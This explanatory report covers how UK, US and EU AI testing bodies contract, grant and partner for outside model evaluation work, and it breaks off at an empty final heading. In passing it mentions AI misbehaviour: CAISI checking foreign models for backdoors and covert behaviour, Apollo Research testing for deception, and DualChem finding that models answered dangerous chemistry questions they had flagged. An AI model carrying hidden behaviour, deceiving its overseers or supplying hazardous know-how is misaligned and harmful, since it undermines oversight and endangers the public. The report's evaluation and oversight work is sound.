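# How governments contract for outside AI evaluation work, and whether awards keep pace with model releases

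## What do government AI testing bodies buy from outside testers?

Several governments run bodies that test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do, such as break into a guarded computer network or coach a novice through a laboratory procedure, and how well its safeguards resist attempts to get around them. Government staff do much of this work themselves and buy the rest, including test questions, expert time, study participants and sometimes a whole study. These purchases must follow the timetable set by procurement and grant law, and developers do not wait for that process to finish before they release the next model.

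The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signs its contracts. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and older contract records use that name. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) describes the institute's mission as minimising the surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid advances in AI. DSIT's search for suppliers in *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) covered nine domains, including chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, criminology, persuasion, autonomous systems, and research on images and audio. One directorate would struggle to employ specialists in all of these, and civil servants cannot meet some of its needs, such as a few hundred members of the public to take part in a study.

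The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by 12 October 2026, when Reuters's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three of its senior officials. The new name matches a September executive order that told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The centre concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and also checks foreign models for backdoors and other covert behaviour, according to NIST's *Center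 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its allocation at just $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, and reported staff departures and no permanent director. Evaluators from other agencies partly make up for the shortage of staff and money.

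Unlike the other two bodies, the EU AI Office is a regulator. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, and it can demand documents, order corrective action and impose fines. Its technical staff also build and run evaluations of those models' capabilities and systemic risks. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) is the best public evidence of what the Office is short of. It advertises about 40 contract posts over 2027, subject to the budget. The call covers model evaluation and red-teaming, offensive cyber capability, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, and computing infrastructure. It shows where the Office wants more people, but doesn't show that it has none in those areas. The Office also wants staff for procurement and contract management, which all three bodies need in order to buy work from outside.

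### The services

All the purchases below are UK AISI's, because DSIT publishes a notice for each contract. CAISI gets at least some of its outside help without payment, from other agencies and research partners.

- Test questions. Deloitte won a £400,000 order in July 2024, recorded in DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), to develop automated benchmarks for chemistry and biology. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method, and an automated one needs no human marker.
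- Grading rubrics and expert baselines. A rubric is a marking scheme for free-form answers. A baseline is the score that human specialists get on the same questions; without it, a model's 60% could mean brilliance or mediocrity. A £950,000 contract with Deloitte, recorded in DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), includes both, along with grading by experts.
- Human uplift studies. These compare people who have a model to help them with people who do not, on the same task. The £950,000 Deloitte contract supports such studies in biology, and DSIT expected subcontractors to do the wet-lab part, 9% of the value or about £85,500.
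- Participant recruitment. DSIT (2025) signed a £5 million contract with Prolific, a company that recruits and pays study participants online. It covers about 20 uplift studies, averaging 200 people for some four hours each, and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people, most with around 1,000 participants and the largest with up to 25,000. The uplift studies alone come to roughly 16,000 hours of participants' time.
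- Cyber tasks. DSIT commissioned a series of capture-the-flag scenarios, exercises in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system, plus a sequence that simulates an attack from beginning to end. The scenarios were to stay non-public. A model that has met a published solution in its training data can pass without the skill.
- Red-teaming, in which testers play the adversary and try to defeat a model's safeguards. The nearest example is a £298,630 contract with the British AI company Faculty, listed in DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024). It is threat modelling more than attack: the task, as DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* describes it, was to map the attack surfaces, attack routes and safeguards of selected closed-source systems.

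Model hosting, the computing service on which a model runs during a test, is not among the nine domains of January 2025. DSIT turned away suppliers of AI deployment and licensing because it already had plenty of other routes to buy those, and UK AISI probably gets hosting through similar general routes. How much hosting a testing body needs depends on the model. A developer can serve its own closed model to the testers, but an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, has to run on machines that the testing body owns or rents, unless the body pays a commercial host.

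### One purchase from start to finish

Public records cover the start and end of the £950,000 chemistry and biology contract. UK AISI wanted to extend its evaluation suite, so DSIT estimated the cost and set a term of twelve months, with a possible six-month extension.

The buyer usually does market research next, asking suppliers what they could offer before it fixes the terms. One example comes from a different purchase, a £19.5 million framework that DSIT was planning in January 2025. DSIT published an early notice on 15 January, invited suppliers to an online meeting on 6 February, and expected to start the competition by publishing the contract notice on 1 May, 106 days after the early notice. It stressed that it might not buy anything.

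DSIT published the formal notice for the chemistry and biology work, *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), on 13 August 2024. Lead time runs from that date because this was the first public notice of the purchase. The procedure was open, meaning that any supplier could bid, and bids were due at 9am on 13 September. DSIT received three bids.

Evaluating the bids then took far longer than bidding. Bidders had to keep their offers open for three months, until mid-December, but DSIT did not sign until 10 February 2025, so bidders presumably agreed to hold their offers longer. It is hard to tell how DSIT scored the bids, because it promised criteria beyond price in the tender notice but listed only price in the award notice. The scoring is clearer for the £5 million order for UK AISI's cyber and autonomy partner, where DSIT gave 70% of the marks to quality, 20% to price and 10% to social value.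 The research organisation Rethink Priorities won that order against 17 other bids.

Lead time ends when the contract is signed, which in this case took 181 days. The supplier has little reason to start sooner, because under DSIT's terms bidders paid for anything they did before the award, and DSIT could choose not to award a contract at all.

Security checks come both before and after the award. For the planned framework, DSIT required bidders to meet Cyber Essentials, the government's basic cybersecurity standard. Winners would handle material marked Official-Sensitive and have to implement a security plan. DSIT has put the same marking on an order form for AI work. For the delivery stage, UK AISI promised Deloitte detailed guidance on each item, and DSIT required weekly reports and meetings in another order form. Award notices don't give a date for the first usable test, so lead time understates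 how long the testers wait.

The measure has two other weaknesses. First, some purchases have no public opening. DSIT placed the July 2024 benchmark order through a list of approved suppliers, which required no opportunity notice, and the award notice appeared on the day of signature. Taken literally, the order's lead time is zero days. A fairer measure would start from the invitation to bid or, failing that, the bid deadline. Second, a notice can appear long after the award, so the signature date is a safer end point. DSIT (2025) dated one notice 9 October 2025 for a UK AISI contract that had run from October 2024 to March 2025.

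### The instruments

An instrument is the legal form in which a government obtains or supports outside work.

- A *procurement contract* is an agreement by which a government buys goods or services for its own use. An open tender, as in the chemistry and biology case, lets any supplier compete for one.
- A *framework agreement* settles terms in advance with selected suppliers. The government then places orders on those terms; an order is one paid piece of work, and the UK term is call-off.
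- A *dynamic purchasing system* (DPS) is a UK and EU list of pre-qualified suppliers that new suppliers can join at any time. UK AISI has ordered benchmarks, cyber research and study participants through one of these, the AI list of the Crown Commercial Service, the UK's central purchasing agency.
- A *basic ordering agreement* (BOA) is a US document that sets terms for future orders. It is not itself a contract and commits no money.
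- An *indefinite-delivery contract* is a US contract under which an agency places orders as needs arise. A ceiling limits the total.
- A *direct award*, or sole-source award in the United States, goes to a chosen supplier without competition. In January 2024 DSIT (2024) gave one worth £235,084 to FutureHouse, of San Francisco, for biology evaluations of models equipped with tools, on the ground that for technical reasons nobody else could supply them.
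- A *grant* supports work of public value that the recipient carries out, and the government does not buy a service for itself. UK AISI's Challenge Fund, described in DSIT's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and welcomed ideas outside its own priority areas.
- A *cooperative agreement* is US federal assistance, like a grant. The agency expects to take a substantial part in the work.
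- An *other transaction* is a US federal agreement outside most procurement and grant rules. Only agencies that a statute authorises can use it.
- A *commercial solutions opening* is a US competition in which the agency states a problem and leaves the method open. Firms reply with short proposals for innovative commercial answers.
- A *prize* rewards a result that an entrant has already produced. Entrants who fall short bear their own costs.
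- A *cooperative research and development agreement* (CRADA) joins a US federal laboratory with outside parties, whom the laboratory does not pay. CAISI has one with the nonprofit OpenMined, which Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, described as work on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential.
- A *memorandum of understanding* records what two bodies intend to do together, usually with no payment. NIST lists one between CAISI and the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, on evaluating AI when the government buys it.

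| Instrument | Who pays | Who may compete | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract by open tender | The buying agency | Any supplier | The agency, through its specification |
| Framework agreement | The agency, order by order | Suppliers selected at the outset | The agency, in each order |
| Dynamic purchasing system | The agency, order by order | Any supplier on the list | The agency, in each order |
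| Basic ordering agreement | The agency, once it places an order | Depends on the order; the agreement alone does not waive competition | The agency, in each order |
| Indefinite-delivery contract | The agency, order by order | Bidders for the contract, then its holders | The agency, in each order |
| Direct award | The agency | Nobody but the chosen supplier | The agency |
| Grant | The agency | Applicants who meet the call's terms | The recipient |
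| Cooperative agreement | The agency | Applicants who meet the call's terms | Recipient and agency together |
| Other transaction | The agency, sometimes with a share from the partner | Depends on the statute and the agency's procedure | Whatever the parties negotiate |
| Commercial solutions opening | The agency, if it makes an award | Firms with an innovative commercial proposal | The agency sets the problem, the firm the method |
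| Prize | The sponsor, to winners only | Anyone who meets the rules | The entrant |
| CRADA | The laboratory pays its partner nothing | Usually no contest; the parties negotiate | Both sides, under a joint plan |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually each side bears its own costs | No contest | Both sides |

### Three kinds of work

How much harm a slow award does depends on when the work has to be ready.

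Outside testers can prepare question sets, rubrics, expert baselines and capture-the-flag scenarios before a model is available, because they don't need access to it to do the work. If the contract comes too late for one model, the materials can still be used to test the next, at least until models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer differ meaningfully.

Timing matters much more for work tied to one model's release. Red-teamers need the actual system with its safeguards, experts can grade only answers the model has already given, and participants in an uplift study of a new model need access to that model. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing before release, but a contractor who signs after the release date is too late to influence it. The findings may still be useful for later versions.

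Standing services, such as Prolific's pool of participants, provide capacity that a testing body can draw on repeatedly. In April 2024 DSIT (2024) awarded the consultancy Capgemini £4.5 million to give UK AISI access to AI specialists through successive statements of work. A smaller contract, listed on the UK government's contracts website, Contracts Finder (2025), bought a year of data from the research firm SemiAnalysis for £38,946. With a standing service, the testing body goes through the slow contracting process once, and each later study needs only an instruction. But these services may not last long. Capgemini's contract ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the government's financial year, as did another research contract, worth up to £4.5 million, that DSIT (2025) had started only on 19 December 2024.

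A single contract can cover more than one kind of work. Under the £950,000 agreement, Deloitte could write its questions months before any model release, but the expert grading had to wait until there was a model to grade.

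## When can the work be funded by a grant instead of a contract?

In the United States, a federal agency can give a grant if it mainly wants to support work that serves the public. If it mainly wants something for itself, such as test results, it has to sign a contract. Congress set this rule in the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977. Agencies had been failing to tell the two relationships apart, according to a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Some had used grants to avoid the procurement rules, while genuine grants came with needless red tape.

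The distinction matters to CAISI because an agency that buys under a contract must follow the Competition in Contracting Act and the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main federal rulebook for purchasing. Neither applies to a cooperative agreement, as the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for federal contract disputes, explained in *CMS Contract Management Services v. Massachusetts Housing Finance Agency* (2014).

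### The principal-purpose test

The Act's text, in the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), sorts agreements by their principal purpose.

- An agency has to sign a procurement contract if its main aim is to obtain property or services, by purchase, lease or barter, for the government's "direct benefit or use".
- It must use a grant when the principal purpose is to transfer something of value, usually money, so that the recipient can carry out "a public purpose of support or stimulation". A federal law must authorise that purpose, and the agency must not expect substantial involvement in the work.
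- It must use a cooperative agreement when the purpose is the same as for a grant but the agency does expect substantial involvement.

The Act doesn't define substantial involvement. It presumably requires more than reading progress reports, such as having the agency's engineers help design the experiments. Involvement only separates grants from cooperative agreements, so an agency that is buying something needs a contract even if it promises to work closely with the supplier.

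An agency may use a contract for work that would qualify for a grant whenever it decides in a specific instance that a contract is appropriate. It may not use a grant for work that requires a contract, unless the White House budget office exempts the particular transaction or programme from the Act.

Grants also need specific legal authority. *Financial Assistance or Procurement* (Sharp, 1998), written for colleagues at NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, explains that an agency's general mission is enough authority for a contract but not for a grant or cooperative agreement. So CAISI can't give a university a grant just because the research would be useful. NIST needs a statute that lets it support that kind of work.

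### When the agency also benefits

Nearly any good research on AI testing would benefit CAISI, so a benefit alone can't determine whether the work needs a contract. According to Sharp, reviewers overturn an agency's choice between a grant and a contract only when it has no rational basis. But GAO and the courts look at the substance of the arrangement, whatever it is called.

In *B-227084.6* (1988), GAO concluded that the Maritime Administration should have used a contract from the start, instead of a cooperative agreement, when it handed a government research facility at Kings Point, New York, to a private operator. GAO judged the agreement's purpose from all the surrounding circumstances and found that the Maritime Administration had bought management services. The facility was going to serve mainly federal agencies, and the Maritime Administration had since given the operator a contract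 without competition. The Maritime Administration had said it wanted to stop competing with private researchers and save on upkeep, and that it had promised the operator no federal business.

The Federal Circuit's 2014 case involved a much larger programme. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) subsidises rents through contracts with landlords. After staff cuts, it paid public housing agencies to administer those contracts. In 2012 HUD called this arrangement a cooperative agreement for the first time and shut out most bidders from other states. GAO recommended a procurement contract, but HUD went ahead anyway. Such refusals are rare. The bidders who sued counted ten between 1997 and 2012, when GAO upheld 1,099 protests.

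The court held that the housing agencies weren't receiving assistance. They had no control over the subsidy money that passed through their accounts, and their fees appeared only to cover the cost of their work for HUD. HUD had referred in its budget request to a plan "to procure the services of contract administrators". Tenants and landlords benefited too, but the court considered this irrelevant because HUD was using the housing agencies as intermediaries to deliver its own programme.

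The Court of Federal Claims had sided with HUD, reasoning that the states were taking on a larger role, as housing law intended, and that HUD's savings did not make the arrangement a purchase. The Department of Justice took the dispute to the Supreme Court and described the programme as joint assistance by HUD and the housing agencies. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2015 (Scalzo, 2015, *Supreme Court's Denial of Cert Means Questionable Future for Certain Cooperative Agreements*). This left the ruling against HUD in place without endorsing it.

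Research agreements can survive a challenge more easily. In GAO's *Energy Conversion Devices, Inc* (1995), a company objected to the Advanced Research Projects Agency's choice of partner for research on manufacturing technology. GAO rejected the protest because nothing showed that the agency mainly wanted supplies or services for the government. But neither research nor work by a university automatically qualifies for a grant. Sharp cited 1978 budget-office guidance that the choice between a grant and a contract depends on the character of the specific transaction, not on the type of activity or recipient.

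### The test applied to AI evaluations

A grant fits open research on evaluation methods. For example, a university might study how much a model's score depends on the wording of the questions, and publish everything. CAISI would learn from the results, but so would everyone else in the field. If CAISI's scientists took a substantial part in the research, a cooperative agreement would fit. Sharp gave a similar example, in which Congress authorises an agency to help a group of universities with research on managing fisheries. A contract would fit instead if CAISI set the research questions to repair its own test suite, because the university would then be doing CAISI's engineering.

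Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a public benchmark that CAISI also plans to use requires a contract. One of Sharp's examples supports a cooperative agreement. In it, an agency that collects environmental data pays to bring users together to advise it on how to archive and distribute the data. This improves the agency's archive, but the main aim is to make the data more useful to the public. A benchmark that lets any company or researcher compare models looks much the same.

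The Maritime Administration case supports using a contract. Making the benchmark public wouldn't do much to help CAISI justify a grant if the evidence showed that CAISI would be the main user. A challenger would look for planning papers that describe a gap in CAISI's own tests, or for a delivery date that matches a scheduled evaluation. CAISI would want to show that outside laboratories had asked for the benchmark and that it would be worth funding even if CAISI never ran it.

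Many benchmarks also need a secret set of questions. If only CAISI received that set, the arrangement would look like a purchase. CAISI might then fund the public questions through a cooperative agreement and buy the secret ones under a contract. Sharp read the Act as allowing different instruments for different parts of a project, though the Act's text refers only to jointly financed projects that draw on more than one programme or appropriation. A contract for the whole benchmark would be legally safer, since the Act always permits one.

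CAISI would need a contract to pay for private tests of one unreleased model, because it would be acquiring a service and the findings would go to CAISI and the developer. The public's interest in safe AI doesn't by itself justify a grant, just as its interest in rent subsidies didn't justify HUD's use of cooperative agreements. The best argument for a grant is that the tests are a small part of a wider programme of open research whose main purpose is to support the field. This argument might work for a few trial runs, but it would become less convincing as CAISI came to depend on the results.

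The Commerce Department also has joint project authority, which Sharp distinguished from financial assistance. It lets the department work with an outside body on a project of mutual interest and pay its own share of the costs. This could suit an evaluation that CAISI and a university both wanted to run, but not a tester who expected CAISI to cover the full cost.

The test still applies when the government pays through a nonprofit. Sharp wrote his memorandum after *TMC, Inc. v. United States Department of Commerce*, a lawsuit by a company that had lost a competition for a subcontract under a cooperative agreement. The company claimed that a Commerce bureau was using the agreement as a ruse. The department then decided that the subcontracted work mainly met the bureau's own needs and belonged in a direct contract.

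CAISI could face the same difficulty with AI Forge, a research forum that DARPA and the National Science Foundation, two federal research funders, were planning in 2026 with CAISI as a third partner. According to Granted AI, a nonprofit would administer the forum, which would fund and manage university-led projects. That looks like ordinary research support, though less so if CAISI used the forum to order tests for itself.

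### The British and EU lines

British and EU law focus more on the exchange between the parties. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 defines a public contract as one for supplying goods, services or works to an authority in return for payment or something else of monetary value. The EU's Financial Regulation, which binds the AI Office because it is part of the Commission, treats a contract as a purchase for a price and a grant as a financial contribution given as a donation.

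These rules probably lead to the same answers as the American one for open research and private tests, but they may distinguish the two versions of the public benchmark more clearly. A university that publishes a benchmark with grant money has supplied nothing in return for that money, even if UK AISI then downloads the benchmark. But if the university must deliver the benchmark to UK AISI by an agreed date for a fee, UK AISI has probably bought it, even if many other people also use it.

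UK AISI's terms fit the idea of a grant as support. In the government's grant listing for the Challenge Fund, AISI (2025) asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Under UK AISI's model grant agreement, the recipient must secure repayment if the government requests it, even after the money has gone to third parties. Britain has no separate category for cooperative agreements, but UK AISI works closely with the people it funds, so some of its grants might well count as cooperative agreements in American terms.

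### UK AISI's grant programmes

UK AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, has the least to do with model testing. It gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to study how to protect critical infrastructure and other systems society depends on, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

The Challenge Fund comes closer, because it supports new evaluations as well as safety tools. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* put its budget at £5 million, enough for 25 grants at the £200,000 maximum or 100 at the £50,000 minimum. Only academic institutions, research bodies and non-profit organisations could apply, so commercial testing firms such as Deloitte were not eligible.

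DSIT listed the fund on Contracts Finder (2025) on 5 March 2025, with "GRANT" as the procedure, and applications closed 149 days later, on 1 August. UK AISI doesn't appear to have published an award date or a list of recipients, so it is hard to tell when, or whether, it made awards. The notice, last edited on 27 October 2025, gives 1 April 2026 as both the start and the end of the contract, so that date is probably a placeholder.

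UK AISI also published two different timetables for the fund. On its *Grants* page, it promised a shortlisting decision two to four weeks after an application, then typically two weeks to prepare a full proposal and up to four weeks for the final decision, or eight to ten weeks in total. The government's grant listing allowed up to 12 weeks for shortlisting and another 12 for the decision, plus time to prepare the proposal. Someone who applied on the last day could have expected an answer by early October 2025 under the first timetable, but might have waited beyond mid-January 2026 under the second.

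The Alignment Project has a clearer record. It funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, and on controlling them when they don't, with typical grants of £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave a launch date of 30 July 2025, a deadline of 10 September, and a planned decision period of 5 to 19 November. The government announced the first awards on 20 February 2026, three months after the last planned date, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

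UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60.

### NIST's awards

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether NIST's recent AI awards are cooperative agreements. On 22 December 2025, NIST announced $20 million for MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres, to set up two AI centres, one for manufacturing productivity and the other for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. NIST calls the deal an "award" and an "agreement" but never names its legal form. It also says it has "expanded its collaboration" with MITRE, so the money may have gone through an existing arrangement.

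The announcement could support either form under the Act. Helping American manufacturers adopt AI is a public purpose that a cooperative agreement can serve. But the centres will also develop technology evaluations, partly to address threats from adversaries' use of AI and to reduce reliance on insecure AI. If federal agencies turn out to be the main users of those evaluations, a contract would fit better. NIST presents the centres as building on CAISI's partnerships, but doesn't say that CAISI will use their evaluations.

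NIST sometimes invites applications before it settles on the type of award. It expected to provide up to $70 million over five years for a manufacturing institute that, according to the December announcement, would bring together expertise in AI, manufacturing and supply chains. In the funding notice, NIST said it intended to use an other transaction but reserved the right to use a cooperative agreement instead, so applicants couldn't be sure which rules they would work under.

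### What a funder gives up

A grant gives the funder less control than a contract, which lets the buyer specify a product and refuse to pay if the supplier delivers something else. In the Alignment Project, applicants proposed their own deliverables and timelines, and a research sponsor from UK AISI helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans. After the award, UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, against reports on agreed milestones, and reviews a final report.

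These powers help UK AISI check that researchers carry out the project they proposed. They probably wouldn't let it redirect a team mid-project because a developer had just released a new model. Under a standing contract, UK AISI could place another order.

Confidentiality is a problem too. The Alignment Project's reviewers assess how applicants will share their findings, whereas UK AISI needs some of its cyber tasks to stay secret. A grant agreement can include confidentiality terms and settle who owns the results. But if only the funder sees the product, the grant is harder to describe as support for the public.

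Other funders can also influence who receives a grant. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, which Anthropic also funds, and each member of the project's coalition may score applications by its own criteria. This is tolerable for open research, but it would be a bad way to choose who tests those companies' models.

In return, the funder hears ideas that it would not have thought to specify. DSIT received three bids for the chemistry and biology contract that Deloitte won, while the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications. A bounty, which pays only for results, can also attract people the funder has never heard of.

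### Are grants faster?

A grant may be faster than a contract because it avoids procurement law and most of the protests that come with it. GAO generally won't review a cooperative agreement unless the law required a contract. In *GAO Affirms No Jurisdiction over Post Award Cooperative Agreement Challenges*, the law firm Wiley advises anyone who believes a contract was required to object before submitting an application. If no one objects by then, the agency has less reason to fear a challenge from losing applicants.

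The British record doesn't show that grants are much faster than contracts. The Alignment Project took 205 days from launch to announcing its awards, compared with 181 days from the public notice to the signing of Deloitte's contract. UK AISI had planned on 98 to 112 days. The comparison is a little unfair to grants, because reviewers had hundreds of applications to read and several funders to satisfy. The government also announced the awards on the last day of an international AI summit in India, so some winners may have heard earlier.

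At eight to ten weeks, the Challenge Fund would have been much faster than Deloitte's contract, if UK AISI kept to that schedule. The slower timetable allowed 168 days for the two decisions alone, so it would have been hardly any faster once the time to write proposals is included. A grant programme also has to be open when applicants need the money. UK AISI said in February 2026 that applications for the next Alignment Project round would open that summer. It later said on its website, in *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

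Choosing the wrong form can delay work by far more time than a grant saves. HUD issued its notice for cooperative agreements in March 2012. Two years later, the Federal Circuit ruled that HUD should have used contracts, and the Supreme Court turned down the government's appeal 13 months after that.

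## What can unpaid research agreements and memoranda achieve?

CAISI can also get outside help without paying for it. A developer can lend it an unreleased model, or a company can write test questions at its own expense. These arrangements need no tender and little money from CAISI's small budget. But an employer usually still has to pay the people who do the work, so CAISI gets only what employers are willing to give.

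### How a CRADA works

The most formal of these arrangements is the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which Congress created in 1986. As defined in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a CRADA lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property to a joint project, and lets the partner contribute all of these plus money. The laboratory can't pay the partner, because the definition rules out federal "funds to non-Federal parties". The definition also excludes procurement contracts and cooperative agreements, so CAISI would need one of those, or another paid instrument, to cover the partner's costs.

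The laboratory can use the partner's money to hire people for the project, and these hires don't count towards the agency's staffing limit. This could help CAISI, which is short of staff, but it would be awkward if the money came from a developer whose models they were testing. The statute requires agencies to review their conflict-of-interest rules but doesn't forbid such funding.

Confidentiality depends on where the information came from. The laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it gets from its partner, which should reassure a developer that shares details of an unreleased model. The laboratory may also protect results of the joint research for up to five years, even against freedom-of-information requests, but only if the results would have counted as trade secrets or confidential business information had they come from the partner. The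 agency can extend this protection to 30 years for some technologies that take longer to reach the market.

Congress wrote these rules with commercial products in mind, and they may not suit secret test questions. Questions written by a company would probably qualify as its confidential information. It is less clear whether questions written by CAISI's staff would, because keeping them secret protects the test rather than a business. The five-year limit matters less, because few AI benchmarks stay useful that long.

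CAISI's CRADA with Scale AI, a company that builds testing and evaluation systems, is the best example of what unpaid work can produce. Its first product was DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on chemistry that someone could use for good or harm. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. Their accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dangerous.

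CAISI chose DualChem's subject, and Scale kept the data private so that the answers wouldn't end up in models' training data. Scale did the work without payment, whereas DSIT had paid Deloitte £400,000 for benchmarks in chemistry and biology. Scale had a commercial reason to work unpaid. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government cared about, so DualChem also serves as a demonstration for a potential customer.

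### The NIST consortium

NIST has also used CRADAs to bring hundreds of organisations into one programme, the AI Safety Institute Consortium. It founded the consortium on 2 November 2023 through a public notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). Organisations applied with a letter describing their expertise and the data, products or models they could offer. NIST took members from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, whereas a buyer running a tender would have compared the applicants' quality. The members then signed a CRADA.

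NIST received more than 600 letters of interest in 75 days for its AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had over 200 members by 8 February 2024. The first members listed by NIST (2024) included Apple, Bank of America and Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour.

NIST asked members for technical expertise in areas from red-teaming to psychometrics. Members could also offer models, computing infrastructure or space for visiting researchers. The consortium's tasks included developing benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, providing testing environments and writing guidance on red-teaming.

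The known results are mostly advice and shared methods. Members helped NIST classify the tools that AI agents use, for example by whether an agent can only read information or can also change it. In October 2026 one of the consortium's task groups gave feedback on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that CAISI had developed the practices with two federal security agencies. This work can improve later tests, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a particular new model is. When members describe the consortium in public, they must now state that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium", according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*.

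The consortium seems to have done little between its early work and 2026. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and shifted its focus towards measurement, innovation and adoption. FedScoop saw this as part of a continuing move away from safety. NIST planned six task groups, including ones on draft standards, evaluation methods, and chemical and biological security, the last of which was a restart of an earlier group. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. By October the consortium had become the NIST SI Consortium, for "Super Intelligence", and had a Task Group 8, so it had presumably added at least two task groups since May.

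Each member organisation must name in its CRADA everyone who works on the consortium's projects, even informally. A new team member can't take part until NIST returns a signed amendment, so a member would find it hard to bring in a virologist for a week if a new model did unexpectedly well on biology questions. NIST can also form separate groups for national-security research, with their own security requirements, and decide alone who joins them, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

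### Access to developers' models

CAISI's agreements with developers give it access to models before their public release, which money often can't buy. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, were memoranda of understanding that NIST announced on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after release, and covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

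On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce secretary's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan. The agreements support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret information about weapons or cyberattacks. Developers often provide versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed. CAISI needs to find out what someone could get from a model if its safeguards failed, and a model that refuses to answer a question about nerve agents may still be able to answer it.

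The agreements let CAISI's staff and evaluators from other agencies use the models, but they don't cover hiring or paying outside testers. To have outside biologists grade an unreleased model's answers, CAISI would need a contract with their employer and probably the developer's permission. NIST didn't say in its announcement whether contractors can share CAISI's access.

The agreements are also voluntary, so a developer can decline to offer its next model. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models on 3 August 2026 but didn't disclose the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still hadn't released the document in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outside testers therefore can't plan their work around it.

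CAISI does not need a research agreement or memorandum to assess open-weight models. For example, it assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026.

NIST can also receive models through its ARIA programme, which studies the risks and impacts of AI. Companies that submit systems to the programme sign a data transfer agreement. The *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* covers software, access credentials and AI-generated data, and is based on NIST's general research powers rather than the CRADA statute.

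### Guest researchers and nonprofits

CAISI can bring in outside experts as well as borrow models. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported that on 19 December 2025 NIST invited AI experts to express interest in working with CAISI. The routes were federal jobs, guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. NIST wanted software engineers, cyber and biosecurity experts, structural biologists and measurement specialists.

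A guest researcher works with the laboratory's staff but usually stays on the payroll of a university or company. The arrangement suits a long project, such as finding out whether one AI model can reliably grade another's answers, because the guest has time to learn how CAISI's tests work. It suits urgent work less well because guests need vetting, and those who work on classified tests need a security clearance. The best-qualified candidates may work for the developers whose models CAISI tests.

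CAISI's mandate includes voluntary agreements with evaluators, so it can cooperate with nonprofits without paying them, as it does with OpenMined. A memorandum with a nonprofit tester could cover exchanging methods or independently checking CAISI's results. The nonprofit would have to find its own funding, perhaps from a foundation whose priorities might differ from CAISI's. If CAISI wants to decide what the nonprofit tests and when, it will generally need to pay.

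A memorandum can also add to CAISI's workload. Under its partnership with the General Services Administration (GSA), CAISI supplies tools and advice on methods so that GSA can test AI systems before other agencies use them, according to GSA. This may still save the government money overall.

### How binding are they?

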